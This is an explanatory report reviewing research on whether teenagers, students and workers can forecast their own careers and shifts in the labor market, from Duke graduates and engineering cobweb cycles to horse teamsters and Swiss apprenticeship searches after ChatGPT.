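For every event in the table except dying, teenagers who gave a higher chance were more likely to experience it. But a few facts about each teenager predicted school enrollment better than the teenager's own percentage did. In *How well can adolescents really judge risk?*, Persoskie (2013) tested how often each kind of information would distinguish a randomly chosen teenager who was in school a year later from one who was not. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time and the teenagers' own percentages 63%.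 Four facts succeeded 71% of the time: whether the teenager was enrolled when surveyed, days absent, any past arrest, and how many classmates planned on college. Adding the percentages to the four facts raised this only to 73%.

Many teenagers who had reason to doubt they would stay in school also expressed no doubt when asked for a percentage. Among those who were out of school a year later, 63% had put the chance of being out of school at zero.

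### Duke students and the fields they entered

*Ex ante returns and occupational choice* (Arcidiacono, Hotz and colleagues, 2020) reports a much more detailed test of occupational forecasts, based on an early 2009 survey of 173 male undergraduates at Duke, a selective private university in North Carolina. The researchers recruited the students with flyers and paid them $20 each. The students estimated the chance that they would pursue each of six career fields and the income they would expect in each field ten years after graduation. They answered for their own major and for five groups of majors they had not chosen.

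Six years later, the researchers used LinkedIn, the university's alumni records and a follow-up survey to find out what 167 of the men were doing four to seven years after graduation. The last two columns of the table divide the men by whether they had entered the field.

| Field | Average stated chance in 2009 | Share who entered | Chance stated by those who entered | Chance stated by those who did not |
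|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 26% | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| Health | 17% | 21% | 42% | 10% |
| Science and technology | 18% | 16% | 35% | 14% |
| Law | 17% | 9% | 39% | 15% |
| Government and nonprofit | 14% | 5% | 30% | 13% |
| Education | 9% | 5% | 12% | 9% |

The answers were a poor forecast for the group as a whole. The share error is 0.22, about the same as for the British fifteen-year-olds in Croll's study who each named a single job (0.23), although Croll used three broad occupational groups and this comparison uses six. More than three-quarters of the error arose because many more of the men went into business than they had expected, and fewer went into law and government.

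The answers contained much more information about individuals. On average, the men had given a 37% chance to the field they ended up in (the fourth column weighted by the shares who entered each field). If every student had stated the group's average chances, that figure would have been about 20%.

Arcidiacono and colleagues looked most closely at business, the only field that attracted men from every major. For each extra 10 percentage points of probability a student had assigned to business, he was about 8 points more likely to be working in it. With perfect forecasts the increase would be 10 points, and the gap between 8 and 10 could be due to chance. On a line fitted to these results, a student who had said 0% had roughly a 22% chance of going into business, and one who had said 50% had roughly a 64% chance. Nearly all the students therefore underestimated their chances, although they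 were good at predicting who was more likely to go into business relative to the others.

Each student's major alone explained 12.5% of the variation in who went into business. The student's stated chance of going into business explained 15.8%, and the two together explained 19.4%. The stated chances predicted better than an obvious fact about each person, which was not true for the teenagers of 1997. Some of this advantage came from seniors, nearly a third of the sample, who answered a month or two before graduation and may already have had job offers. Without them, the stated chance explained 9.4% and the major 8.2%.

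Many more men went into business than had expected to. Arcidiacono and colleagues note that they had asked about jobs ten years after graduation but checked earlier, so some men might still move into law or government. This probably doesn't explain much, because in their 2016 follow-up, 112 of the men gave new estimates of their chances of working in each field at the ten-year mark. The averages were 41% for business and 8% for law, close to the shares already working in those fields.

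The other explanation is the recession that was under way when the students answered. The number of people taking the American law school entrance test peaked in 2009–10 and had fallen by 45% five years later. A shock like this, or a new technology that changed hiring across a profession, affects everyone considering that career, so a larger survey would not correct the resulting error.

These men were older than the teenagers in most career surveys and had chosen or nearly chosen a major, which rules out many jobs. They also attended a university whose graduates can enter almost any profession. The survey grouped jobs into broad fields, with engineers and software developers together in science and technology, so the answers could not show whether students foresaw one job growing at the expense of another.

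The students also knew something about their future pay. Among the 81 men who reported earnings in 2016, those who had expected to earn 10% more in their chosen field seven years earlier were earning about 4% more than others with the same major and field. The students also knew their own tastes, and young people may report these more reliably than anything else. In the follow-up, the men expected to earn on average about $30,000 a year less than they would in their best-paid field, because many were likely to choose another one.

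### Students' forecasts of pay and employment

A student can correctly expect to earn more than a classmate and still greatly overestimate their own income. Jerrim studied expected amounts in *Who Has Realistic Income Expectations*, using a national sample of 4,434 American men who were asked in 1994, at about age 20, to predict their annual income at 30. Each man gave only one figure, so the answers don't show how unsure he was.

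The median man expected to earn $40,000 at 30, about 50% more than the $26,695 Jerrim estimated he would earn. The last interviews took place when the men were about 26, so Jerrim had to project their income at 30 from their pay between 23 and 26. The projection is probably not far off, since his average wage of $29,600 is close to the $28,900 that 30-year-old men earned in a separate government survey. To meet their expectations, the men would have needed their pay to grow by about 15% a year after age 26, while typical growth for such workers was under 6%.

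A more serious doubt is that Jerrim assumed the men answered in 1994 prices, although the question did not tell them to. If they had allowed for inflation of 2.5% a year, their $40,000 would be worth about $31,000 in 1994 prices, and the overestimate would fall from 50% to about 17%.

The men were also too optimistic about their future occupations, and inflation cannot explain that error. About 11% of those still studying at 20 expected to be engineers at 30, but 6% were engineers at 26. For artists and entertainers, the shares were 8.5% and 2.5%. Based on each occupation's typical pay, Jerrim found that the jobs the whole group expected would have paid about 20% more on average than the jobs they held.

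The men already working at 20 were no more realistic about their income than the students. They overestimated it by about 60%, compared with about 50% for students, and some groups of students were within 10%.

Students have done much better at predicting whether they would work at all. Gong and his colleagues followed students at Berea College in Kentucky, which mainly admits people from low-income families. *Marriage, Children, and Labor Supply* (Gong, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner, 2020) reports the chances that 418 of them, halfway through college, gave of working full-time, part-time or not at all at ages 23, 28 and 38. On average, men gave an 82% chance that they would be working full-time at 28, and women gave a 67% chance. Both expected the gap to come from young children, and expected little difference between men and women without young children.

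The researchers then surveyed the graduates every year for about a decade and found that these beliefs were very accurate on average. Men and women without children worked similar amounts, but mothers and fathers of young children worked very different amounts. However, the students expected to marry and have children somewhat sooner than they did.

This is a better record than that of the high school girls Kuziemko and colleagues studied. Since about 1990, almost none of those girls had said they would be homemakers, although 15% to 18% became homemakers. The Berea women, on average, gave a 9% chance that they would not be working at 28. Asking for probabilities probably helped, because a woman who thinks she will most likely have a job can still report some chance that she won't. But the Berea students were also older, and the graduates had all finished college, so the form of the question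 may not explain the whole difference.

### Workers' chances of losing their jobs

The largest body of evidence on probability questions about work comes from asking adults the chance that they will lose their job in the next 12 months. In a survey that Manski helped design, 3,561 American workers answered this question between 1994 and early 1998. The median answer was 5%, and at least a quarter of workers said zero, but a minority who saw a serious risk raised the average to 14.7%.

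Workers' estimates of their chance of losing their job predict who will lose one, but they tend to be too high. Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that these estimates were a meaningful predictor of later job loss in a long-running study of Americans over 50. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), reports that workers typically overestimate the chance, especially in downturns, while people who have lost their jobs typically underestimate how long they will be out of work. Du, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles*, cite a 2012 study by Dickerson and Green, which found that workers were too pessimistic but that those who worried more lost their jobs more often.

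Du and colleagues also tested whether workers' average answer tracks job losses across the whole economy. They used the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations, which has included the job-loss question since 2013 and covers about 1,300 heads of household at a time. They converted the 12-month chances into three-month ones and compared the average with the share of employed people who became unemployed over the following three months. The correlation was 0.51. It would have been higher without the COVID-19 pandemic, when job losses rose far above what workers had expected.

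A correlation of 0.51 means only that the two series tended to rise and fall together. To judge how much workers had missed, Du and colleagues built a statistical forecast from about 600 economic indicators and survey forecasts, using only information available at the time. It accurately predicted movements into and out of work three months ahead, except in sudden crises such as the start of the pandemic. Workers' own expectations changed too little and too late by comparison. Workers with less education, who are most likely to lose their jobs in a recession, adjusted the slowest.

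The pattern makes sense if workers know more about their own workplace than about the economy. An employee may notice that orders are falling, that a manager has stopped filling vacancies or that their contract ends in June, details that national statistics don't show for individual workers. Such knowledge usually concerns one employer, so it helps identify which workers are at risk but is much less useful for predicting a change that affects many employers at once. It also usually covers only the next few months, whereas a teenager's career expectation has to cover ten or fifteen years.

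Most 15-year-olds lack even the advantage of having a career employer to observe. Adults polled about what AI will do to jobs in general are also answering a question that goes well beyond one workplace.

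## Whether young people's entry into occupations leads or follows the market

The courses and jobs that young people choose could predict labor shifts better than their survey answers do, because people may think harder when their own time and money are at stake. A teenager can write "engineer" on a survey form without committing to anything, but engineering students spend four years on the degree, pay tuition and give up what they could have earned in that time.

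Students who enroll in a field do not always go on to work in it. ASEE Prism (2019), a magazine for engineering educators, reported that freshmen's interest in engineering rose after 2007 and that 10.8% still planned to study it in 2016. Between those years, however, engineering's share of bachelor's degrees rose only from 4.5% to 5.2%. Some students may have lost interest or found the courses too hard. About a third of the 70,000 to 75,000 people who finish an American engineering degree each year take jobs outside engineering, according to Freeman and Salzman's (2018) introduction to *U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy*.

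Enrollment gives forecasters early warning if young people leave an occupation before employers cut hiring, but if they leave afterward, it only reflects a change already visible in hiring.

### Students who choose by today's pay

In a cobweb cycle, students choose by today's pay and reach the job market years later, when pay has changed. The economist Richard Freeman used the idea to explain the ups and downs of engineering in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). The model has two equations:

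N = a + b·w

w = D − c·N

In the first equation, N is the number of students who enter, w is starting pay when they choose, and b is how many more students each extra dollar attracts. In the second, w is starting pay when those students graduate, D is employers' demand for engineers, and c is how far pay falls for each extra graduate.

In this example, pay is in thousands of dollars and graduates are in thousands, with a = 10, b = 0.5, c = 1 and D = 100. Starting pay of $60,000 attracts 40,000 students, and employers pay 40,000 graduates $60,000, so nothing changes from year to year. Then D jumps to 130. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) gives the founding of NASA in 1958 as a real example of such a jump. Training an engineer takes years, so employers compete for the same 40,000 graduates and pay rises to $90,000.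 Four classes of students then respond in turn.

| Class | Pay when they choose | Graduates four years later | Pay when they graduate | Pay at graduation if b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $90,000 | 55,000 | $75,000 | $54,000 |
| Second | $75,000 | 47,500 | $82,500 | $97,200 |
| Third | $82,500 | 51,250 | $78,750 | $45,400 |
| Fourth | $78,750 | 49,375 | $80,600 | $107,600 |

In the last column, students respond more strongly to pay, and *a* is −32 so that the market still starts from 40,000 graduates at $60,000.

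Substituting the first equation into the second gives the rule behind the table. Pay settles at (D − c·a) / (1 + b·c), which is $80,000 in the first case, and each class multiplies the gap between pay and that level by −b·c. When b·c is 0.5, a gap of +$10,000 becomes −$5,000, then +$2,500, −$1,250 and +$625. The swings die out only if b·c is below 1. At exactly 1 they repeat forever, and at 1.2 each is a fifth larger than the one before.

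Every class in this model uses the persistence baseline, assuming that today's pay will last. The assumption is wrong because the whole class acts on it. A forecaster who treats enrollment as a sign of demand would also be wrong. Demand rises once and then stays at 130, but enrollment rises and falls twice, and each fall would lead the forecaster to think that demand for engineers had dropped.

Kuehn and Salzman argue that engineering is prone to such cycles because its long, tightly prescribed curriculum makes supply lag behind demand, and because firms can't easily find substitutes for engineers' skills, so a shortage can raise pay sharply.

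Petroleum engineering in this century resembles the first two rows of the table. Oil companies had hired few new engineers for decades, then raised starting pay sharply in the early 2000s. Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018) found in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* that American universities graduated four times as many petroleum engineers in 2013 as in 2003, almost all of them U.S. students. Two leading departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, saw the danger and tried to limit enrollment, but other universities admitted the students. Freeman and Salzman report that by 2015 there were five times as many graduates as in 2005–06, more than the industry was hiring, and oil prices had just fallen. The glut was partly due to the students' own choices, but also to the fall in oil prices, which few of them could have foreseen when they enrolled.

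### Students who work out what will happen next

A student who understood the model would expect pay to fall from $90,000 and settle near $80,000. If every student did the same, 50,000 would enroll and the market would settle after a single class. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen made roughly this argument in reply to Freeman. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes their model, in which pay depends on the number of working engineers and on things that shift demand, such as research spending. Entry depends on the pay students expect over a career, the appeal of other professions and how many people entered the year before.

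In the cobweb model, a freshman considering engineering looks only at pay and ignores how many students are ahead of her. In Ryoo and Rosen's model, she is less likely to choose engineering when the school is crowded, because she expects to compete with those students when she graduates.

Ryoo and Rosen also modeled students' expectations in four ways, basing them on current pay alone (as in the cobweb model), past pay, the pay engineers later received, or a mixture of past and later pay. They concluded that students look ahead, which makes supply less volatile than the cobweb model implies. In the published version, *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), they found that enrollment was "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects and that a model with some forward-looking elements fit reasonably well.

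Later pay is an imperfect measure of what students expected. If pay moves in long, smooth waves, pay today and pay four years from now will usually be similar, so a student who looks only at current pay will seem to have some foresight. Participants in the workshop where Ryoo and Rosen presented the model also pointed out that turning points are much harder to forecast than trends, and that researchers can identify them in the data only years later. Students may therefore judge steady growth in engineering quite well and still fail to foresee when a technology will reverse it.

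Immigration has made both accounts less accurate since about 1990, when the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers. Employers can now hire engineers from abroad within about a year, so the National Academy of Engineering expects faster cycles with smaller changes in pay.

### Computer science in the dot-com boom and bust

American colleges have been through at least two booms and busts in computer science. The first peaked in the early 1980s, and the second came with the internet companies of the late 1990s, whose share prices collapsed in 2000.

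Stanford's *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?* reports that the number of computer science degrees rose every year from 1997 to 2003. Students choose a major about two years before they graduate, so these classes chose theirs between about 1995 and 2001, during the boom, and the largest of them graduated after the crash.

Freshmen's interest in computer science fell soon after the market did. The share who intended to major in it dropped by over 60% between fall 2000 and fall 2004, according to the Computing Research Association's *Interest in CS as a Major Drops Among Incoming Freshmen* (2005). The number of students who declared the major fell less, by 39% over about the same period, in a survey that covers only universities with doctoral programs. That number kept falling for three more years and reached 7,915 in fall 2007, down from 15,958 in fall 2000, according to THE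 Journal's *Further Declines in Computer Science, but Turnaround May Be on the Horizon* (2008).

The crash therefore came first, followed by the declines in freshmen's plans and new majors, and then in degrees about three years later. IEEE-USA InSight's *A Tech Bubble Killed Computer Science Once, Can It Do So Again?* likewise describes students turning away because the bubble had burst. Stock prices are only a rough guide to hiring, and a yearly count of new majors can't show a lead or lag of a few months. Still, none of this evidence suggests that students as a group left the field before job prospects worsened.

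Women may be an exception. Their interest in majoring in computer science fell by 80% between 1998 and 2004, according to Columbia Computer Science's *CRA* (2005), a blog post on the Computing Research Association's analysis. If much of that fall came before 2000, women turned away during the boom. But by 2004 their interest was 93% below its 1982 peak, so a long-term decline would explain the early drop at least as well as foresight about the crash.

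Experts were also slow to notice that demand for the computer science major was falling. In March 2003, Cohoon and Chen wrote in *Migrating Out of Computer Science* that demand appeared to have leveled off since 2000, but it had already been falling for more than two years.

Worry about jobs lasted longer among families than among students in the field. In 2008, Doeppner, of Brown University's computer science department, told The Brown Daily Herald that he heard little worry about jobs from his students and spent more time reassuring the parents of high school seniors. In the same article, Jay Vegso of the Computing Research Association noted that the class of 2007 had started college in 2003, in the aftermath of the crash.

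The flight from the computer science major was wrong as a forecast that computing was finished. Fortune (2026) describes the major as one of the safest choices in higher education for more than a decade, as technology companies' need for programmers drew a new surge of students.

### Computer science enrollment in 2025 and 2026

That surge has ended. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrollment records from American colleges, counted 8.1% fewer undergraduates in computer and information science at four-year institutions in fall 2025 than a year earlier, according to Zur Muhlen (2026), in *University Computer Science department remains hopeful in the age of AI*. The year-on-year decline was 8.4% in spring 2026, Fortune reports. Graduate enrollment in the field fell 14.0% in fall 2025, while enrollment across all subjects rose 1.0%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse.

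Part of the decline in computer science enrollment is due to a change in how programs are classified. Data science and data analytics got their own codes in the federal list of college programs in 2020, and by fall 2025 the Clearinghouse counted nearly 80,000 students in them, some of whom would previously have enrolled in computer science. The graduate figure is even harder to interpret as students' judgment about AI, because many graduate students in computing come from abroad and depend on visas.

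American technology companies began large layoffs in late 2022, and computer science enrollment began to fall well after that. At the University of Tennessee, undergraduate enrollment in the subject grew every year from 2015 to 2024, rising from 291 students to 672, then fell to 555 in 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science degrees in 2026 than in 2025, or almost 14% fewer, according to Bensen's *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford* (2026). The 2026 graduates would have chosen the major in about 2024.

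Total enrollment in a major reacts slowly because it includes students who chose the major up to four years earlier. The number of students newly choosing it can change much faster. At Carleton College in Minnesota, MarketWatch found 73 computer science majors among the seniors and 34 among the juniors. Carleton students declare a major by the end of their second year, so the number choosing computer science fell by more than half between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Carleton is one small college, but a similar drop nationwide would take years to show fully in total enrollment.

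So far the order resembles that of 2000, with hiring falling first and students following. It is unclear from the timing why they followed, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, just as the layoffs began. A student who avoided computing in 2024 could have been reacting to the job market, to predictions about AI, or to both. News coverage doesn't separate the two explanations. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists AI-driven uncertainty in technology fields among the influences on enrollment in fall 2026, alongside costs and new limits on federal loans for graduate students.

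If students are only following the market, the cobweb model applies. The small classes now choosing computer science will graduate around 2028 to 2030, and if employers want as many programmers then as they do today, those graduates will be scarce and well paid. If AI has reduced the need for programmers by then, they won't be, even though the same number enrolled.

### Teamsters and the motor truck

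Young workers in the 1910s may have anticipated the market better than students of engineering and computing. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn freight wagons. The United States had about 10,000 registered trucks in 1910, 250,000 in 1916 and more than a million in 1920. Early on, it was far from certain that trucks would replace horses. In 1913 a writer in *Scientific American* calculated that horses could haul a half-ton load farther on a dollar than a gasoline truck, though not as far as an electric one.

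The researchers counted teamsters in the original census records.

| Census | Male teamsters | Share of employed men |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 407,747 | 1.75% |
| 1910 | 421,983 | 1.38% |
| 1920 | 350,657 | 1.07% |
| 1930 | 177,815 | 0.47% |

Records linking individual men from one census to the next show who became teamsters and who left the occupation. Between 1910 and 1920, men who had been 20 at the start of the decade became teamsters at 66% of the rate for men of that age in the previous decade. Those who were already teamsters at 20 stayed at about 80% of the earlier rate. The oldest men were more likely to become teamsters, and more likely to remain teamsters, than old men had been in the previous decade.

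The last finding is the most informative. Any shrinking occupation gets older, because few people join and experienced workers stay where their skills are worth most. But that doesn't explain why a man near the end of his working life would take up driving horses as trucks came in. General laborers, a large group that many teamsters came from or moved to, showed no comparable pattern by age.

### Why pay rises when the young stay away

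Cavounidis and colleagues explain the old men's behavior with a model in which the threat of a new technology raises an occupation's pay before the technology arrives. For example, a young man in 1912 might be able to earn $15 a week in some other trade for his whole working life. Teamsters also earn $15, but he thinks there is an even chance that trucks will arrive by the midpoint of his working life and cut teamsters' pay to $9 for the second half.

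At $15, driving horses is now a bad choice for him, because he would average $15 in the first half and $12 in the second, and he could earn $15 in both elsewhere. So he stays out, and so do others his age. Meanwhile, older teamsters retire, and the freight companies still need as many wagons driven as before because the trucks haven't arrived yet, so they have to offer more.

Pay rises until a young man is again willing to take the job, which happens at $17. He would earn $17 in the first half of his career and, with an equal chance of $17 or $9, an expected $13 in the second half, for an average of $15. Cavounidis and colleagues call the extra $2 an "obsolescence rent", which compensates young workers for the risk of being stuck in a declining occupation.

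A man with only the first half left to work runs no such risk. For him $17 is better than $15, so he joins.

When the trucks arrive, companies need far fewer teamsters and pay drops. In the model, pay first falls below its eventual level because too many men are still in the trade and cannot all leave at once. The effect depends entirely on workers finding it hard to switch. If the young man could leave without losing anything the day the trucks came, he would not need the extra $2. The risk may also often be small. Swedish workers in declining occupations lost only 2% to 5% of their earnings on average, so the extra pay could be too little to notice.

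The pay record fits the model, with reservations. Cavounidis and colleagues compared union pay scales for two-horse teamsters of all ages in Boston, Chicago, New York, St. Louis and San Francisco with scales in similarly paid trades such as carpentry. By 1919 teamsters' relative pay was 8.1% higher than in 1913–16, though the rise was only marginally significant, and it then fell 19.8% in a single year.

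But the rise began in 1917, when the United States entered the First World War, which could have raised demand for hauling. The researchers reply that railroad tonnage stayed about the same from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919. That is weak evidence about demand for teamsters, because most of them hauled goods within cities.

The timing of the young men's decisions is also uncertain. Newspapers and *Scientific American* remained cautious about trucks until the end of the war, and the census shows only where men worked in 1910 and 1920. Some of those who avoided the trade may have done so in 1919, when army surplus trucks were already flooding the market. If many did, some of the apparent foresight was a quick reaction to the market.

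Still, young teamsters who left the trade were more likely than older ones to move into the motorized work that was replacing it. In the 1920s, about 13% of the youngest who left became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5% of the oldest.

### Dressmakers and today's truck drivers

An earlier version of the paper, by Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2023), adds the example of dressmakers and milliners (hat makers), most of whom were women. They made each item to fit the customer until ready-made clothes from factories and department stores replaced their work. Their numbers were still growing between 1900 and 1910, from about 409,000 to 435,000, but fell to about 235,000 by 1920.

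Young women were turning away from dressmaking and millinery before employment in those trades fell. The share of employed 25-year-old women who were dressmakers or milliners dropped from 8.59% in 1900 to 5.01% in 1910, while the share among employed women over 55 barely moved, from 5.27% to 4.82%. Total employment in 1910 still suggested a healthy trade, but the drop among 25-year-olds would have worried a forecaster.

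There are no consistent pay figures for these women, so the second half of the theory remains untested. The number of employed women also rose by two-thirds in that decade, and young women may have taken new jobs because they liked them better, without thinking about ready-made dresses. Their reasons matter little for predicting which trades will shrink, but they matter a great deal for learning whether the young understood a technology.

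Truck drivers may now be in the teamsters' position because of self-driving trucks, but the evidence is mixed. The average age of Americans entering the job rose by about a year and a half between 2004–06 and 2020–22. But the theory predicts that the youngest people will be the most reluctant to enter, and among people under 38 they were not. Government surveys disagree on whether the number of truckers is falling, and the pandemic disrupted all of them. The researchers note that self-driving trucks seem to have been "five years away" for a decade.

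The 2024 version instead uses 301 American occupations and Frey and Osborne's automation risk scores. From 2005 to 2019, employment in an occupation with a score of 1 grew 3.5% a year more slowly than in one with a score of 0, while pay grew about 0.4% a year faster. The average age of its workers also rose by almost a year more over the period. The theory predicts all three differences, and they appeared even among occupations that had been growing before the scores came out. Coelli and Borland found, however, that the scores are a poor guide to any one occupation. Minimum wage increases in several states during those years could also explain the faster pay growth, since many high-scoring jobs are badly paid.

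If the theory is right, students who choose occupations by current pay are likely to be misled. In 1918, for example, they would have seen teamsters' wages rising and taken that as a reason to become teamsters.

### Robots and community colleges

Young people responded to industrial robots after the robots had reached their area. *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment* (Di Giacomo and Lerch, 2023) compared U.S. local labor markets that adopted robots at different rates and found that about four more people enrolled in college for each additional robot. American employers added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, according to an article by Di Giacomo and Lerch on an earlier version of the study, so the effect could amount to nearly half a million students, though scaling up local estimates to a whole country is risky.

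Most of the extra students were between 18 and 35 and went to community colleges, which offer two-year degrees. More of them graduated in applied fields than before.

Young people's reasons for enrolling in college matter more for forecasting than how many enrolled. They might enroll because they expect degrees to be worth more in an automated economy, or because the factory jobs they would otherwise have taken no longer exist. In the earlier article, Di Giacomo and Lerch gave some weight to the first reason, arguing that young people saw the pay gap between graduates and others widening. In the published study, they attribute the increase in enrollment mainly to the second reason, since students gave up less by studying when there were fewer decent jobs for people without a degree.

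Choosing college because local jobs are scarce does not require predicting the future job market. A rise in a town's community college enrollment is good evidence that jobs there have become scarce, but a forecaster could also learn this from local unemployment figures.

### Using entry and pay together

Enrollment predicts fairly well how many trained people will look for work. In the cobweb example, 55,000 students enroll and 55,000 graduates enter the job market four years later. Enrollment predicts much less well how many people employers will want, which is what a technology mainly affects.

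Entry figures are more useful to a forecaster alongside pay figures. Between 1910 and 1919 the number of teamsters fell while their relative pay held steady and then rose, so the supply of teamsters was probably shrinking faster than demand for them. In the 1920s both their number and their relative pay fell, as one would expect once trucks had replaced wagons. The same test could apply to programmers. If students are avoiding computer science because they expect job losses that haven't happened yet, starting pay for new graduates in the field should rise relative to other graduates' as classes shrink. If they are reacting to losses that have already happened, relative starting pay should be flat or falling. The test is harder to use in the first few years, because the large classes that enrolled before 2025 are still graduating.

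The age of new entrants is a second clue, and researchers can observe it without waiting for a class to graduate. A threatened occupation that starts to attract older newcomers while young people stay away looks different from one that people of all ages avoid.

Young people's choices of occupation also change the labor market they are supposed to predict. One teenager telling a survey that she won't become a programmer has no effect on the job market, but thousands enrolling in something else do, and the effect can go either way. Their absence makes the remaining programmers scarcer and better paid, so people who enter the field anyway may do well, and the expectation of decline will look mistaken. But scarcity also gives employers a reason to automate. In *Generative AI and Career Choices*, Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026) report that young people in Switzerland shifted their apprenticeship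 searches away from AI-exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared. They write that a shortage of willing recruits could push firms to automate more or move work abroad. Young people's pessimism about those occupations would then prove correct partly because they avoided them.

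## How news about automation and generative AI changes young people's choices

Enrollment figures can't show whether students are reacting to layoffs, visa rules or headlines about AI. Researchers can separate these causes if news arrives on a known date, or if they give information to some students and not to others. Economists in Switzerland and the Netherlands have used both methods to study teenagers who were about to choose an occupation.

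### Swiss apprenticeship searches after ChatGPT

About two-thirds of Swiss students go into an apprenticeship after compulsory school. They choose one of about 240 occupations and train in it for three or four years. Most start looking about a year ahead, and firms sign the first contracts in October or November for the following summer. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, in the middle of this hiring season.

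Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023), in *This Time It's Different*, found that searches on Switzerland's official apprenticeship vacancy website fell by about 8% after ChatGPT launched. Students use the site to look for openings in a particular occupation near home. The researchers counted daily searches for each occupation in each canton from January 2021 to June 2023 and compared the numbers before and after the launch. They adjusted for occupation, month, year, day of the week and holidays to account for regular patterns such as the drop in searches at Christmas.

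The fall measures the effect of ChatGPT only if nothing else changed at the same time, and Goller and colleagues give several reasons to think nothing did. Swiss media hardly mentioned ChatGPT before the launch and then covered it heavily, often with examples of work it could do. When the researchers repeated their analysis with a false launch date a few weeks earlier, they found no effect. Firms also advertised about as many apprenticeships as before, so students were not responding to a shortage of places.

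The estimate probably rests on less than the full two and a half years of search data. Goller and colleagues let the level of searches differ by year because the number of school leavers varies, and ChatGPT was available throughout their 2023 data. If they used calendar years, the 2023 level would absorb any lasting effect, and the estimate would come almost entirely from comparing December 2022 with December 2021. A simple comparison that does not adjust for season, year or occupation shows a fall of about 6%. In the published version, Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2025) added a method that looks for a sudden break at the launch date and again found a decline in both the short and the medium term.

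### Which occupations lost the most searches

The fall was much larger for some kinds of work than for others. The 2023 version reports results as log differences, which the table converts to percentages.

| Occupations | Fall in searches after the launch |
|---|---|
| Routine mental work | 17% |
| Non-routine mental work | 11% |
| Non-routine manual work | 6% |
| Routine manual work | 3% |
| Highest demands on the local language | 14% |
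| Lowest demands on the local language | 5% |
| Low automation risk score | 11% |
| Medium automation risk score | 8% |
| High automation risk score | 7% |

Press reports, such as Swissinfo's *Swiss youth in vocational training seek jobs less prone to automation*, describe the largest figure, 18%, as a fall in interest in office and commercial apprenticeships. In the paper, it covers all routine mental occupations. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 5% to 27%. Even so, the difference between routine mental and routine manual work is probably real.

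Young people's interest shifted from office work toward manual trades such as masonry, as Goller told Swissinfo, but only in relative terms, because searches for manual occupations also fell. The shift did not fill the building trades, where one in four apprenticeships stayed empty in the summer of 2025, according to Swissinfo.

The last three rows of the table use Frey and Osborne's automation risk scores, which proved a weak guide to employment before ChatGPT. Searches fell most in the occupations rated low-risk. The economist Michael Webb's 2019 ratings of AI exposure give a similar result, with searches falling about 10% in the least exposed occupations and 7% in the most exposed. But fewer than one in ten of the observations with a Frey and Osborne score come from low-risk occupations, and the gap between 11% and 7% could be due to chance. The evidence that students turned away from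 mental and language-heavy work is stronger than the evidence that they went against expert predictions.

### Fewer searches but no fewer contracts

A search takes a student a few seconds, so a fall in searches could mean very little. Goller and Wolter (2023), in *Reaching for Gold!*, measured how far searches carry over into training. When an occupation won a gold medal in a skills competition, searches for apprenticeships in it rose by about 7% compared with occupations that won nothing, and firms and students signed about 2.5% more apprenticeship contracts in it.

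The number of contracts did not drop, according to the published version of the ChatGPT study, though it would have dropped by about 3% if the fall after ChatGPT had carried over at the same rate. But the quality of applicants declined, particularly for commercial employees, the apprenticeship that Swiss firms offer most often. This makes sense if popular occupations have more applicants than places, because when some applicants leave, firms can still fill the places, but with weaker candidates.

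Forecasters can therefore learn little from the searches about how many young people will train as commercial employees, but more about which ones will.

### What young people would give up to avoid automation

The search data don't show why students turned away from these occupations. They may have feared losing their jobs or disliked the idea of working with AI. Gschwendt and colleagues separated the two motives with a choice experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical options that differ in a few known ways. They included it in an official Swiss survey in early 2025 and analyzed the answers of 7,285 adolescents aged 13 to 16.

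Each respondent chose three times between two training programs, each leading to an occupation described by four features:

- a monthly salary of 6,500, 7,000 or 7,500 Swiss francs
- the share of daily tasks done with generative AI, which was 10%, 40% or 70%
- the risk that technology would completely replace the occupation within five years, which was 10%, 30% or 50%
- whether workers were expected to keep training outside working hours

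The researchers then estimated how much salary each feature was worth to respondents. The average respondent wanted 853 francs more a month, or 12.2% of a typical salary, to accept a risk of replacement 20 percentage points higher, and 113 francs more to use AI for 20 percentage points more of their tasks. They would have given up 639 francs a month for an occupation with continuing training. Girls wanted more than boys for both the extra risk (920 francs against 790) and the extra AI use (187 against 49).

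When Gschwendt and colleagues allowed the features to interact, respondents liked AI as long as it didn't threaten the occupation. If the risk stayed the same, they would have given up about 100 francs a month to use AI for 20 points more of their tasks. If the risk also rose by 20 points, they wanted 117 francs in compensation for the extra AI use, on top of what they wanted for the risk. They also preferred moderate use, valuing increases between 10% and 40% of tasks but wanting 462 francs in compensation for every 20 points between 40% and 70%.

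The respondents were willing to give up 12.2% of their pay to avoid a 20-point higher chance of losing their occupation. Leaving aside the timing of the loss and any dislike of uncertainty, they chose as if losing it would reduce their pay by 61%, since 0.20 × 61% = 12.2%. Swedish workers in declining occupations lost only 2% to 5%. Complete replacement within five years would be much worse than a slow decline, but the gap suggests that the respondents either feared a catastrophe or reacted strongly to the word "risk".

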